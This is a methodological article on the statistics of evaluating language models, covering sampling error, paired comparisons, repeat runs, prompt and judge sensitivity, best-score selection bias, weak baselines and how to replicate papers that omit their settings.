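In this invented example, an evaluator tests two models, A and B, on the same 500 questions using four prompt templates and two token limits. Each score is the percentage of questions that the model got right.

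| Token limit | Prompt | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 62 | 55 | 7 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 58 | 57 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 59 | 58 | 1 |
| 32,000 | 1 | 66 | 71 | −5 |
| 32,000 | 2 | 63 | 72 | −9 |
| 32,000 | 3 | 69 | 69 | 0 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 62 | 72 | −10 |

Which model scores higher depends on generation length. A leads by 5 points on average at 4,000 tokens and B leads by 6 at 32,000, so their averages over all eight setups are nearly equal, at 63 for A and 63.5 for B. Someone who ran only one setup could have found anything from an 11-point lead for A to a 10-point lead for B.

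The higher limit raised A's average by 4 points and B's by 15. With every prompt, it shifted the gap by 10 to 12 points in B's favour.

The evaluator's conclusion should specify the token limit. With these four prompts, A scored higher than B at 4,000 tokens, and B scored at least as high as A at 32,000. Calling the models equally good would mislead users at either limit. The evaluator should also publish the truncation rates, because B may write too much to finish within 4,000 tokens.

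### Sampling error

The 500 questions are only some of those the evaluator could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to the next. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

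A score of 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 56% to 64%.

This formula assumes the questions are independent. Some benchmarks include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

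*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Sampling error applies only to claims about the wider set, which are usually the ones people care about.

The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, count only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. These intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing (2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*) added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The leaderboard's order is therefore less certain than it looks, although overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal.

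### Comparing models on the same questions

With prompt 1 at 4,000 tokens, A leads by 7 points. If the models had answered different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of this lead would be √(2.2² + 2.2²) = 3.1 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 13 points. Much of that uncertainty would come from the chance that one model got an easier set.

Both models answered the same questions, so that can't have happened. Only the questions on which they differ affect the gap. Suppose that A alone is right on 70 questions and B alone on 35, which gives the lead of 35/500 = 7 points. The standard error is then

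√(70 + 35 − 35²/500) / 500 = 0.020

or 2.0 points, and the interval narrows to between 3 and 11 points. This paired comparison requires no extra runs. The evaluator just has to keep the mark for every question instead of only the averages.

Readers who have only the published averages can still estimate roughly whether a gap is statistically significant. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. In the example that is 2.2 points, so a gap in a single setup has to exceed about 4.3 points to be significant, and five of the eight gaps do. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for ratings.

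Checking eight gaps separately also makes it more likely that at least one will look real by chance. This risk grows quickly with the number of models, since six models make 15 pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and argues that a ranking also needs a correction for the number of comparisons.

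With only two models, the evaluator can avoid most of this by testing the average gap at each limit. For every question, they average A's marks over the four prompts, subtract B's average, and calculate the standard error from the 500 differences. If the gap on each prompt has a standard error of 2.2 points, the standard error of the average gap can't be larger. The choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the leads of 5 and 6 points, and even less likely to explain the 11-point shift between the limits.

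### Why one run isn't enough

A model can answer the same question differently on a second run. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran ten reasoning strategies (ways of getting a model to work through a problem) 30 times each. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its closest rival in 77% of head-to-head runs. A researcher who compared these two strategies using one run of each would have had almost a one in four chance of not seeing the better one win.

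Lowering the temperature to 0 is a poor way to reduce variation between runs. Potatmitis and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature 0 as at 0.7. Miller gives another reason to avoid it. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If temperature 0 removed all randomness, the model would get the first right every time and the second wrong every time. The runs would agree, but two questions of nearly equal difficulty would seem completely different in difficulty.

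A better solution is to run each question several times and average the scores. In an example from Miller, the questions' chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and two-thirds of the variance of a single answer comes from variation between runs. With 500 questions, the standard error would then be 2.2 points with one answer per question and 1.6 with four. More repeats could not bring it below 1.3, because the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

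Repeats help more in a paired comparison, because pairing already removes much of the variation between questions. Wang gives figures for two models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Without pairing or repeats, the scores have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding repeats reduces it to between 2 and 4.

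The number of repeats a test needs depends on the model. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests models on counting objects in images, ran every model three times in each condition. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. Two single runs must differ by about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 × √2) to be distinguishable, which is half a point for Astra and almost seven points for Kimi K3. A standard deviation from three runs is very rough, so the real difference in variability may be smaller. *DecoyCount* therefore pools all the conditions and uses a threshold of 1.93 points throughout. This threshold is sensible for most of its models but probably too low for Kimi K3, which *DecoyCount* warns against judging on a single run.

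### Splitting the variance between questions and prompts

When an evaluator runs every question with several prompts, some of the variation in the marks comes from the questions and some from the prompts. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The distance of any mark from the overall average is the sum of two parts:

y − overall average = (question's average − overall average) + (y − question's average)

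The evaluator squares both sides and averages over all the marks. The product of the two parts drops out, because the distances from a question's own average add up to zero for that question. This leaves

total variance = variance between question averages + average variance within questions

Take two questions and four prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
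| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

1. Six of the eight answers are right, so the overall average is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
2. Both question averages are 0.25 away from 0.75, so the variance between questions is 0.25² = 0.0625.
3. The variance within question 1 is 0 and within question 2 it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average is 0.125.

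Two-thirds of the variance is therefore within questions, but the prompts may not be the cause. The model might get question 2 right half the time whatever the prompt. Four single runs would often produce two right answers in that case too, and the calculation would still attribute 0.125 to the prompts.

The evaluator can distinguish these explanations by repeating the runs. Suppose the evaluator runs question 2 ten times with each prompt. If the model is always right with prompts 1 and 3 and always wrong with prompts 2 and 4, the prompts account for the whole 0.125. If it is right about five times in ten with every prompt, variation between runs accounts for nearly all of it. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figure for the prompt's share, about half for most open models, is an upper bound.

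The split can also show differences between tests with similar scores. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another than the argument questions did. Adding questions would therefore help more on the tables, while repeating questions would help more on the arguments.

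### Small shares and large effects

Messing estimates that the prompt accounts for only 2.7% of the variance in the average MMLU score. This does not contradict Romanou and colleagues, who split the variance of single answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out when answers are averaged.

The prompts also differed. Romanou and colleagues added typos and stray quotation marks, while Messing used four clean prompts whose average scores ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't ask for an answer letter, because many replies to it were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%, so one bad prompt can determine the result of an analysis.

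Prompt wording can account for a tiny share of the variance of single answers and still affect a model's score substantially. At 4,000 tokens, model A averages 61%, so the variance of its single answers is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238. The variance of its four prompt averages is 0.00075, or 0.3% of that. But the standard deviation of those averages is the square root of 0.00075, or 2.7 points, which is more than the sampling error from 500 questions.

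Adding questions doesn't reduce this error. With N questions, V prompts and R runs of each combination, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

variance of the average score = Q/N + P/V + I/(N × V) + E/(N × V × R)

Q is the variance between questions, P is the variance between prompts, E is the variance between runs, and I measures how much the best prompt depends on the question. With 5,000 questions instead of 500, the sampling error of A's score would fall from 2.2 points to 0.7, but the error from using a single prompt would stay at about 2.7.

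An interval that ignores the prompt therefore gets more misleading as the number of questions grows. Messing tested this on data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, but used a judge model in place of the voters. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise concludes that no number of extra questions removes the error caused by disagreement between judges.

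Messing recommends running a small pilot to find out where the variance comes from before spending the main budget. In a safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance of the average, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each roughly halved the standard error at nine times the cost. A full grid with eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original test and reduced the standard error only slightly further. Three judges are too few to estimate the 44% precisely, but the advice to add judges before repeats seems sound for that test.

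Four prompts is also a very small sample. In the worked example, A's leads at 4,000 tokens are 7, 1, 11 and 1 points. If these prompts are a random sample from a larger set, the 95% interval for A's average lead over the whole set runs from about −3 to 13 points, even when the 500 questions are treated as fixed. The evidence that A leads with these four prompts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it leads with prompts like these in general. The shift towards B at the higher limit is a safer conclusion, because it appears with all four prompts. However, the measured shifts all fall between 10 and 12 points, and single runs would rarely give results so close together, so the true shifts probably vary more than this.

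### Choosing what to report

These are the usual summaries of the invented results:

| | A at 4,000 | B at 4,000 | A at 32,000 | B at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 61 | 56 | 65 | 71 |
| Worst prompt | 58 | 54 | 62 | 69 |
| Best prompt | 65 | 58 | 69 | 72 |
| Range | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Prompts on which the model leads | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The mean is the best single figure for a claim about typical use, as long as the prompts resemble what people type. The worst case is the right figure for a claim that a model is reliable. The best case is useful to a company that will tune its prompt before using the model, but each model should be scored with its own best prompt. Prompt 3 is the best for A and the worst for B at both limits, so using it for both models would favour A.

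The range, the worst case and the best case all get more extreme as the evaluator tries more prompts, even if the prompts make no difference. Under Miller's assumption about difficulty, the score on 500 questions has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points between runs. Four equally good prompts would then have an average range of 3.8 points, and 20 would have an average range of 6.8. B's ranges of 4 and 3 points may therefore reflect only variation between runs. A range means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of prompts and the range from the same number of reruns of one prompt.

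The share of setups in which a ranking holds bears directly on which model is better, but it counts a 1-point lead as much as an 11-point lead. A leads with all four prompts, which sounds decisive, but two of those leads are well within chance. The share also depends on which setups are in the grid. If the evaluator had tested three low limits and one high one, A would have led in most setups.

For the worked example, we would report the mean gap and its interval at each limit, the share of prompts on which each model leads, and the full table of 16 scores. We would not report a mean across the two limits, because no user runs a model at the average of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

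### Estimating the spread from part of the grid

With 100 prompts instead of four, the evaluator would need 50,000 answers from each model at each limit. If they can collect only 2,000, each prompt gets 20 questions. A score based on 20 questions has a standard error of about 11 points, so the 100 scores would vary widely even if all the prompts were equally good.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a method called PromptEval to deal with this. It works in four steps:

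1. The evaluator picks combinations of prompt and question at random, but keeps them balanced, so that each prompt gets about the same number of questions and each question about the same number of prompts.
2. They fit a statistical model that gives each prompt a quality q and each question a difficulty d. In the simplest version, the probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + exp(d − q)).
3. The fitted model predicts the answers for the combinations that the evaluator didn't run.
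4. The evaluator averages the real and predicted marks for each prompt and looks at how the 100 averages are spread.

For a prompt with q = 0.5, the model predicts 73% correct answers to a question with d = −0.5 and 27% to one with d = 1.5. If a prompt happened to get hard questions, the method adjusts for their difficulty, whereas a raw average would underrate the prompt.

On three benchmarks, PromptEval estimated the spread of scores across prompts much better than raw averages did. It often needed only 200 answers per task to estimate the median prompt's score accurately. Estimating the scores of the best and worst prompts took more, which is unsurprising because few of the answers come from them. On MMLU, it estimated the spread over 100 prompts using about as many answers as running the whole benchmark with two prompts.

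The simplest version assumes that a better prompt is better for every question, so it can't represent a prompt that helps on algebra but hurts on history. Maia Polo and colleagues also found that different models do best with different prompts, so the evaluator should fit each model separately. Running the same combinations for A and B keeps the comparison paired.

They suggest reading the 5th percentile as the performance an inexperienced user would get and the 95th as what an expert prompt writer could achieve. That holds only if the prompts resemble what such people write. Their MMLU prompts differed mainly in formatting, so the 5th percentile there is a poor guide to performance on a beginner's badly explained request.

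The method also works for judge prompts. In a test of 100 prompts for a judge model that compared four similar models, the order of the four changed in 36% of cases.

### The Arena-Hard judge

In the Arena-Hard benchmark, a judge model compares two models' answers to difficult requests. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) varied the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1, while keeping the same 500 requests and the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini.

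Three design choices with two options each gave eight setups. The judge used either Arena-Hard's own criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either explained its reasoning before the verdict or gave only the verdict. It was given either a description of the task as help with coding or no such description. Yorke ran the default setup three times and each of the others twice, all at temperature 0.

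The score runs from 0 to 100, and 50 means the two models are level. Each outcome is a win for one of the models or a tie.

| Change from the default setup | Change in score | Requests with a different outcome | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | About 1 point | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description added | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
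| Verdict only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The last column subtracts the average rerun rate of the two setups. With only the verdict, for example, reruns changed 5.6% of outcomes, so the excess is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2. *JudgeSense* (2026) similarly repeats one prompt unchanged and subtracts the resulting disagreement. More than a quarter of the outcomes changed when accuracy was put first, but the reruns show that most of those changes would probably have happened anyway.

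The total score changes little because the changes in individual outcomes largely cancel out. Between the first two default runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. The total is therefore stable enough for a rough comparison of two models, but single verdicts are not reliable enough to use as training data or to flag unsafe answers. Even a small change in the total can alter a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. The three default runs put GPT-4.1 mini in 11th, 7th and 11th place out of 28.

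Asking for only the verdict raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, while the winner switched in just 4% of cases. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 53.5 to 49.4, taking it from slightly ahead to about level. This setup also removed the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the experiment can't show whether the missing reasoning caused the change.

These rates are probably higher than usual, because Yorke chose two models that performed almost equally well, and the outcomes changed most often on requests where the judge had only a weak preference. The judge would have fewer weak preferences if one model were clearly better.

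### What an ablation cannot show

Even a large ablation with many repeats leaves several questions open.

- It can't show that the test measures the right thing. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech. Its results could be very precise and still miss much of the problem.
- It can't show which setup is correct. Yorke's judge was much more consistent when it gave only a verdict, but a judge that called every comparison a tie would be perfectly consistent. Finding the more accurate setup requires answers that people have checked.
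- It can't show what happens outside the options tried. The worked example gives no evidence about 128,000 tokens, where A might catch up, or about prompts in another language. A new version of either model would also need a new test.
- It can't explain an effect without further evidence. B gained 15 points from the higher limit, but only the truncation rates and the replies themselves can show whether B used the extra tokens to reason better or merely to finish.
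- It can't prove that a setting has no effect. With 500 questions and a standard error of 2.2 points, a real difference of 2 points would usually go unnoticed. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 4,700 questions.

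## How unreported choices inflate results and defeat replication

The previous section assumed that the evaluator has the scores from every setup. Readers of a paper usually get one score per model and a partial description of how the researchers obtained it. The missing information can mislead them in three ways:

- Nobody wrote a choice down. The software may have filled in a temperature or token limit without the researchers noticing. This can move a score in either direction and spoil a later replication.
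- The researchers made a choice after seeing results. They tried several prompts and reported the one with the best score, which tends to make the score too high.
- The researchers put more effort into their new method than into its baseline, the existing method or model they compare it with. This exaggerates the gap between the two, even if the new method's score is accurate.

All three can happen without any intent to mislead. Researchers look for a bug when their new method scores badly, and often find a real one, but they have no reason to look when the baseline scores badly.

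### The arithmetic of reporting the best score

Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and their measured scores are normally distributed around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about how much scores on 500 questions vary between runs. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who reports only that score will report about 73.1%.

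| Prompts tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

Even four prompts are enough to add 2 points. In this example the whole lead is luck, so it would disappear on new questions.

In practice some prompts really are better than others. If the prompts' true scores have variance s² and luck adds variance e², then on average

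real share of the lead = s² / (s² + e²)

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt this formula from animal breeding, where it predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring inherit. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 1.6. The measured scores still have a standard deviation of 2 (1.44 + 2.56 = 4), but 36% of their variance comes from real differences between prompts. Of the best prompt's 3.1-point lead, 1.1 points would remain on new questions. That gain is specific to the prompt's wording, so someone who words the request differently shouldn't expect it.

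When researchers choose a prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, lucky results on the first set don't inflate the reported score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that choosing a prompt differs from training on the test questions because it leaves the model unchanged. The reported score is still too high if the same questions are used to choose the prompt and to score it.

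Hu and Tang measured the effect with GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and returns the version with the best score. They gave it 16 questions for choosing among versions, then tested the winner on 600 others. Two of the tasks are TREC, which involves sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, and Banking77, which involves sorting messages from bank customers. These are the average gains over the starting instructions, in percentage points:

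| Task | Gain on the 16 questions | Gain on the 600 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

When the program had 256 questions to choose with, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. The table shows how wrong a researcher could be by treating the program's internal score as the result. It doesn't cast doubt on the results in the GEPA paper, which were reported on separate test questions.

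A separate test set stops working if the researcher looks at the score, changes the prompt and tests again, because the researcher is then using the test questions to choose the prompt. The set also has to be big enough to give a precise estimate. In another of Hu and Tang's experiments, using 64 new questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates of the gain were still typically off by about 6 points.

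Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use the available questions more fully by splitting them many times, choosing prompts on one part, testing them on the other, and averaging the results. In their main experiments, however, each shortlisted prompt's weight barely depends on its score. A prompt with 73% accuracy gets only 3% more weight than one with 70%. The result is therefore close to the average over the shortlist, and someone who uses the best prompt might do better.

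Selection also inflates the top score in a ranking when nobody picks a favourable result, because the leader owes its place partly to luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for SWE-bench Verified by repeatedly drawing random samples of its 500 tasks and ranking all 173 entries again. By their estimate, luck added 0.9 points to the top score of 79.2%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still be real improvements, because each previous record was also the best of many scores and so was probably too high as well. Comparing the old and new leaders task by task would be a better way to check.

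### Unequal effort

Suppose a new method and its baseline are equally good, but researchers try ten prompts on the new method and one on the baseline. With the numbers from the example above, the new method will seem 3.1 points better. Testing on new questions removes 2.0 of those points, but the other 1.1 remain because the new method has a better prompt. Trying the same ten prompts on both methods solves this. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) therefore recommends giving the baseline the same tuning budget as the new method.

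Weak baselines are common outside language-model research too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves a class of physics equations faster than conventional methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the conventional methods perform.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on improving models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its answers. One of these papers had reported that even random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500, 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points. Most of the seven reported a score for the starting model that was well below the one its developer had published or the one it got in standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model does when tested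 properly.

Chandak and colleagues suspect ordinary mistakes in the setup, such as the wrong prompt format, poor answer extraction, an unsuitable temperature or a low token limit. If they are right, training may mainly have taught the models to answer in the format the scorer required. They compared published numbers instead of rerunning the tests, so the causes are partly guesses. Some of the developer's scores also came from prompts with solved examples, which the papers didn't always use. But adding examples takes almost no effort, and a training method that improves reasoning should raise scores more than examples do.

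### *A Sober Look* at reasoning gains

Many of the standardised scores came from an earlier study that Prabhu co-wrote, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). It begins by listing how researchers had tested 21 open reasoning models on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of runs from 1 to 64. The researchers had used at least seven testing libraries.

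Hochlehnert and colleagues then ran ablations on nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, testing them on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another competition, with 40 problems) and MATH-500. They first kept the hardware and software the same and varied only the seed, the number that starts the software's random draws, running each model with 20 seeds.

"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. Fifteen is too high for a standard deviation on 30 problems, which can't exceed 9.1 points (0.5/√30) if a model's answers to different problems are independent. It is more likely the gap between the best and worst runs. In the paper's final results, the standard deviation for most models is between about 3 and 9 points on AIME 2024, and it is usually below 2 on MATH-500. This is still a serious problem for AIME, where a single problem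 is worth 3.3 points. The paper recommends at least ten runs on tests this small. Averaging ten runs reduces a standard deviation of 5 points to 1.6.

Other settings changed the scores even after averaging over several seeds. These are the largest changes they found for any model:

| Setting | Largest change in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
| Top-p, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens | 8 |
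| Computing cluster, on AIME 2024 | 8 |
| Testing library, on AIME 2024 | 4.5 |

The last two figures are probably too high. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five clusters will differ by about 4 points by chance, even with ten runs on each. The 4.5-point difference between libraries is based on three runs per library and could also be due to chance. The other model in that comparison scored 26.6% with both libraries.

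They compared prompts that used a maths instruction inside the model's chat template, the template alone, or the bare question. Models trained to follow instructions scored highest with the maths instruction and lowest with the bare question. Lowering the token limit also reduced scores, by an amount that depended on the model and the test. A paper that doesn't report both settings therefore omits something that can affect scores as much as the method it describes.

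Finally, they retested the published models in one standard setup, with ten runs on the small tests and three on the others. Several teams had applied reinforcement learning to the same starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. These are the average scores of four of the results:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
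| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The Open-RS team claimed gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these almost entirely disappeared on retesting. DeepScaleR's gains held up. Hochlehnert and colleagues call FastCuRL's gains modest and STILL-3's not significant.

That may be too harsh on STILL-3. One of their main charts compares the gains with the spread of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3's lead on AIME 2024 is 6.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 from variation between runs, so it is probably a real improvement on those 30 problems. Its lead of 1.7 points on the 2025 problems could easily be chance.

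Reinforcement learning worked better on models without earlier instruction training. Three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, but the developer's instruction-trained version scored 82.9%. One method, LIMR, gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and lost one point on AIME 2025, which suggests it had adapted to the older problems.

The most convincing gains came from training models to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Training another Qwen model this way produced OpenThinker and raised the score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. These models are all small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning helps the leading models of late 2026. The warning about tests with 30 questions still applies.

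Safety test results can depend on the seed too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models on harmless instructions and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests they then fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 73% with one training seed and 82% with another. A team comparing two training methods with one run each could have mistaken that gap for a safety improvement. The study's main finding was more stable, since the training made the models less safe in every case.

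### When the score is a claim about people

Social scientists use language models to label large numbers of texts and then report the results as facts about the people who wrote them. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three open models label 280 tweets about abortion as against, in favour or neither. According to the human labels, 67.5% were against. Kotte used four prompts that a careful researcher might plausibly choose, and got these shares:

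| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions only | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Adds a reminder about safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Describes the model as a labelling function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Lets the model reason briefly first | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

The choice of prompt alone moved Mistral's estimate of the share of tweets opposing abortion from 37.1% to 53.9%. Two papers using the same model and tweets could therefore disagree on whether most of the tweets opposed abortion. The prompt that allows reasoning also changes how much the model writes, and Mistral's estimates under the other three prompts differ by only 6.8 points. The reasoning prompt produced Mistral's best estimate but Qwen's worst.

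All 12 estimates are far too low, so averaging over the prompts wouldn't have helped. Detecting the error requires human labels, and comparing overall shares with them isn't enough. In a test on hate speech, Zephyr's estimate that 43.0% of the tweets were hateful matched the share in the human labels exactly, but the model had missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones. Someone choosing a prompt by its overall share could easily pick one whose errors cancel out.

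*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined how far such choices could change a study's conclusions. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published work with 18 models and several prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant effect, some combination of model and prompt produced one. In 68.3% of cases where there was a real difference, some combination produced a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction.

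These figures describe what someone determined to cheat could do with every available combination, including weak models. Part of the risk comes from running many tests, since 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^20). More worrying for honest researchers, a reasonable setup with the best models tested led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one. The labelling task explained much more of that risk than the choice of prompt, which explained very little. Fixing the prompt in advance would therefore prevent cherry-picking but leave most of the accidental errors.

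### Do developers inflate their own scores?

Epoch AI found that published scores were not generally unreliable. It compared developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, with its own runs, using one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 1.7 |
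| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and they average 0.7 points. This is good evidence against large inflation on this test. Small inflation is harder to rule out, because Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points and a model's published score could be 4 points too high without failing the check. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers published are higher than Epoch AI's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is at most a hint of slight inflation.

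GPQA-Diamond is also easy to repeat because its questions are public, its answers are single letters, and the prompt makes little difference to modern reasoning models. Developers know that outsiders will rerun it. The comparison is much weaker evidence about tests that involve agents, judge models or a company's private questions, where a rerun needs many more settings and may be impossible.

It also doesn't conflict with Chandak and colleagues' findings. Developers have a much stronger incentive to run their own model properly than people who use it as a baseline. A sensible first check on any paper is therefore to compare its baseline scores with those published by the baseline's developers.

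### Replicating a paper that omits its settings

A replicator who wants to test a paper with an incomplete description can work through four steps.

1. **Ask for the logs.** The most useful ones contain the full prompt, reply and mark for every question. With these, the replicator can look for cut-off replies and rescore the answers without running the model. Authors often don't answer, however. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, wrote to the authors of five papers about training models to make fewer factual errors, and only one team had replied when they published.
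2. **Recover the defaults from the code.** The replicator should use the version from the time of the original tests, because defaults change, and look up the prompt template, sampling settings, token limit, extraction rule and treatment of failed requests. The code may not match the paper, as Amatya and colleagues found. With one of the methods, every run at the learning rate in the released code ended with a model that refused to answer questions.
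3. **Run the plausible setups.** For each setting that is still unknown, the replicator lists the values that the authors could reasonably have used, before seeing any scores. Both the new method and the baseline should run in every setup, several times if the test is small.
4. **Compare the published scores with the range.** The range should allow for luck in the original run as well as differences between setups.

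Suppose a paper reports 71% for a new method and 64% for its baseline on 500 questions, but leaves out the prompt, temperature and token limit. A replicator tries four prompts, two temperatures and three limits, which gives 24 setups. The new method scores between 62% and 73%, and the baseline between 60% and 72%. Both published scores lie inside these ranges, so the missing settings could explain either one. But when both methods use the same setup, the new method never leads by more than 3 points, compared with the 7 points in the paper. The most likely explanation is that the authors ran the two methods in different setups or chose the new method's setup after seeing its scores.

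A published score that falls inside the range is only weakly supported. If plausible setups give scores from 40% to 80%, almost any published score would fit, and the replicator learns mainly that the paper's result means little without its settings.

A score outside the range doesn't show that the original was wrong, either. The difference may be due to chance. If single runs on the same 500 questions have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, two correct runs will differ by more than 5 points about one time in 20. The original evaluation may also have used a setting that the replicator didn't think of.

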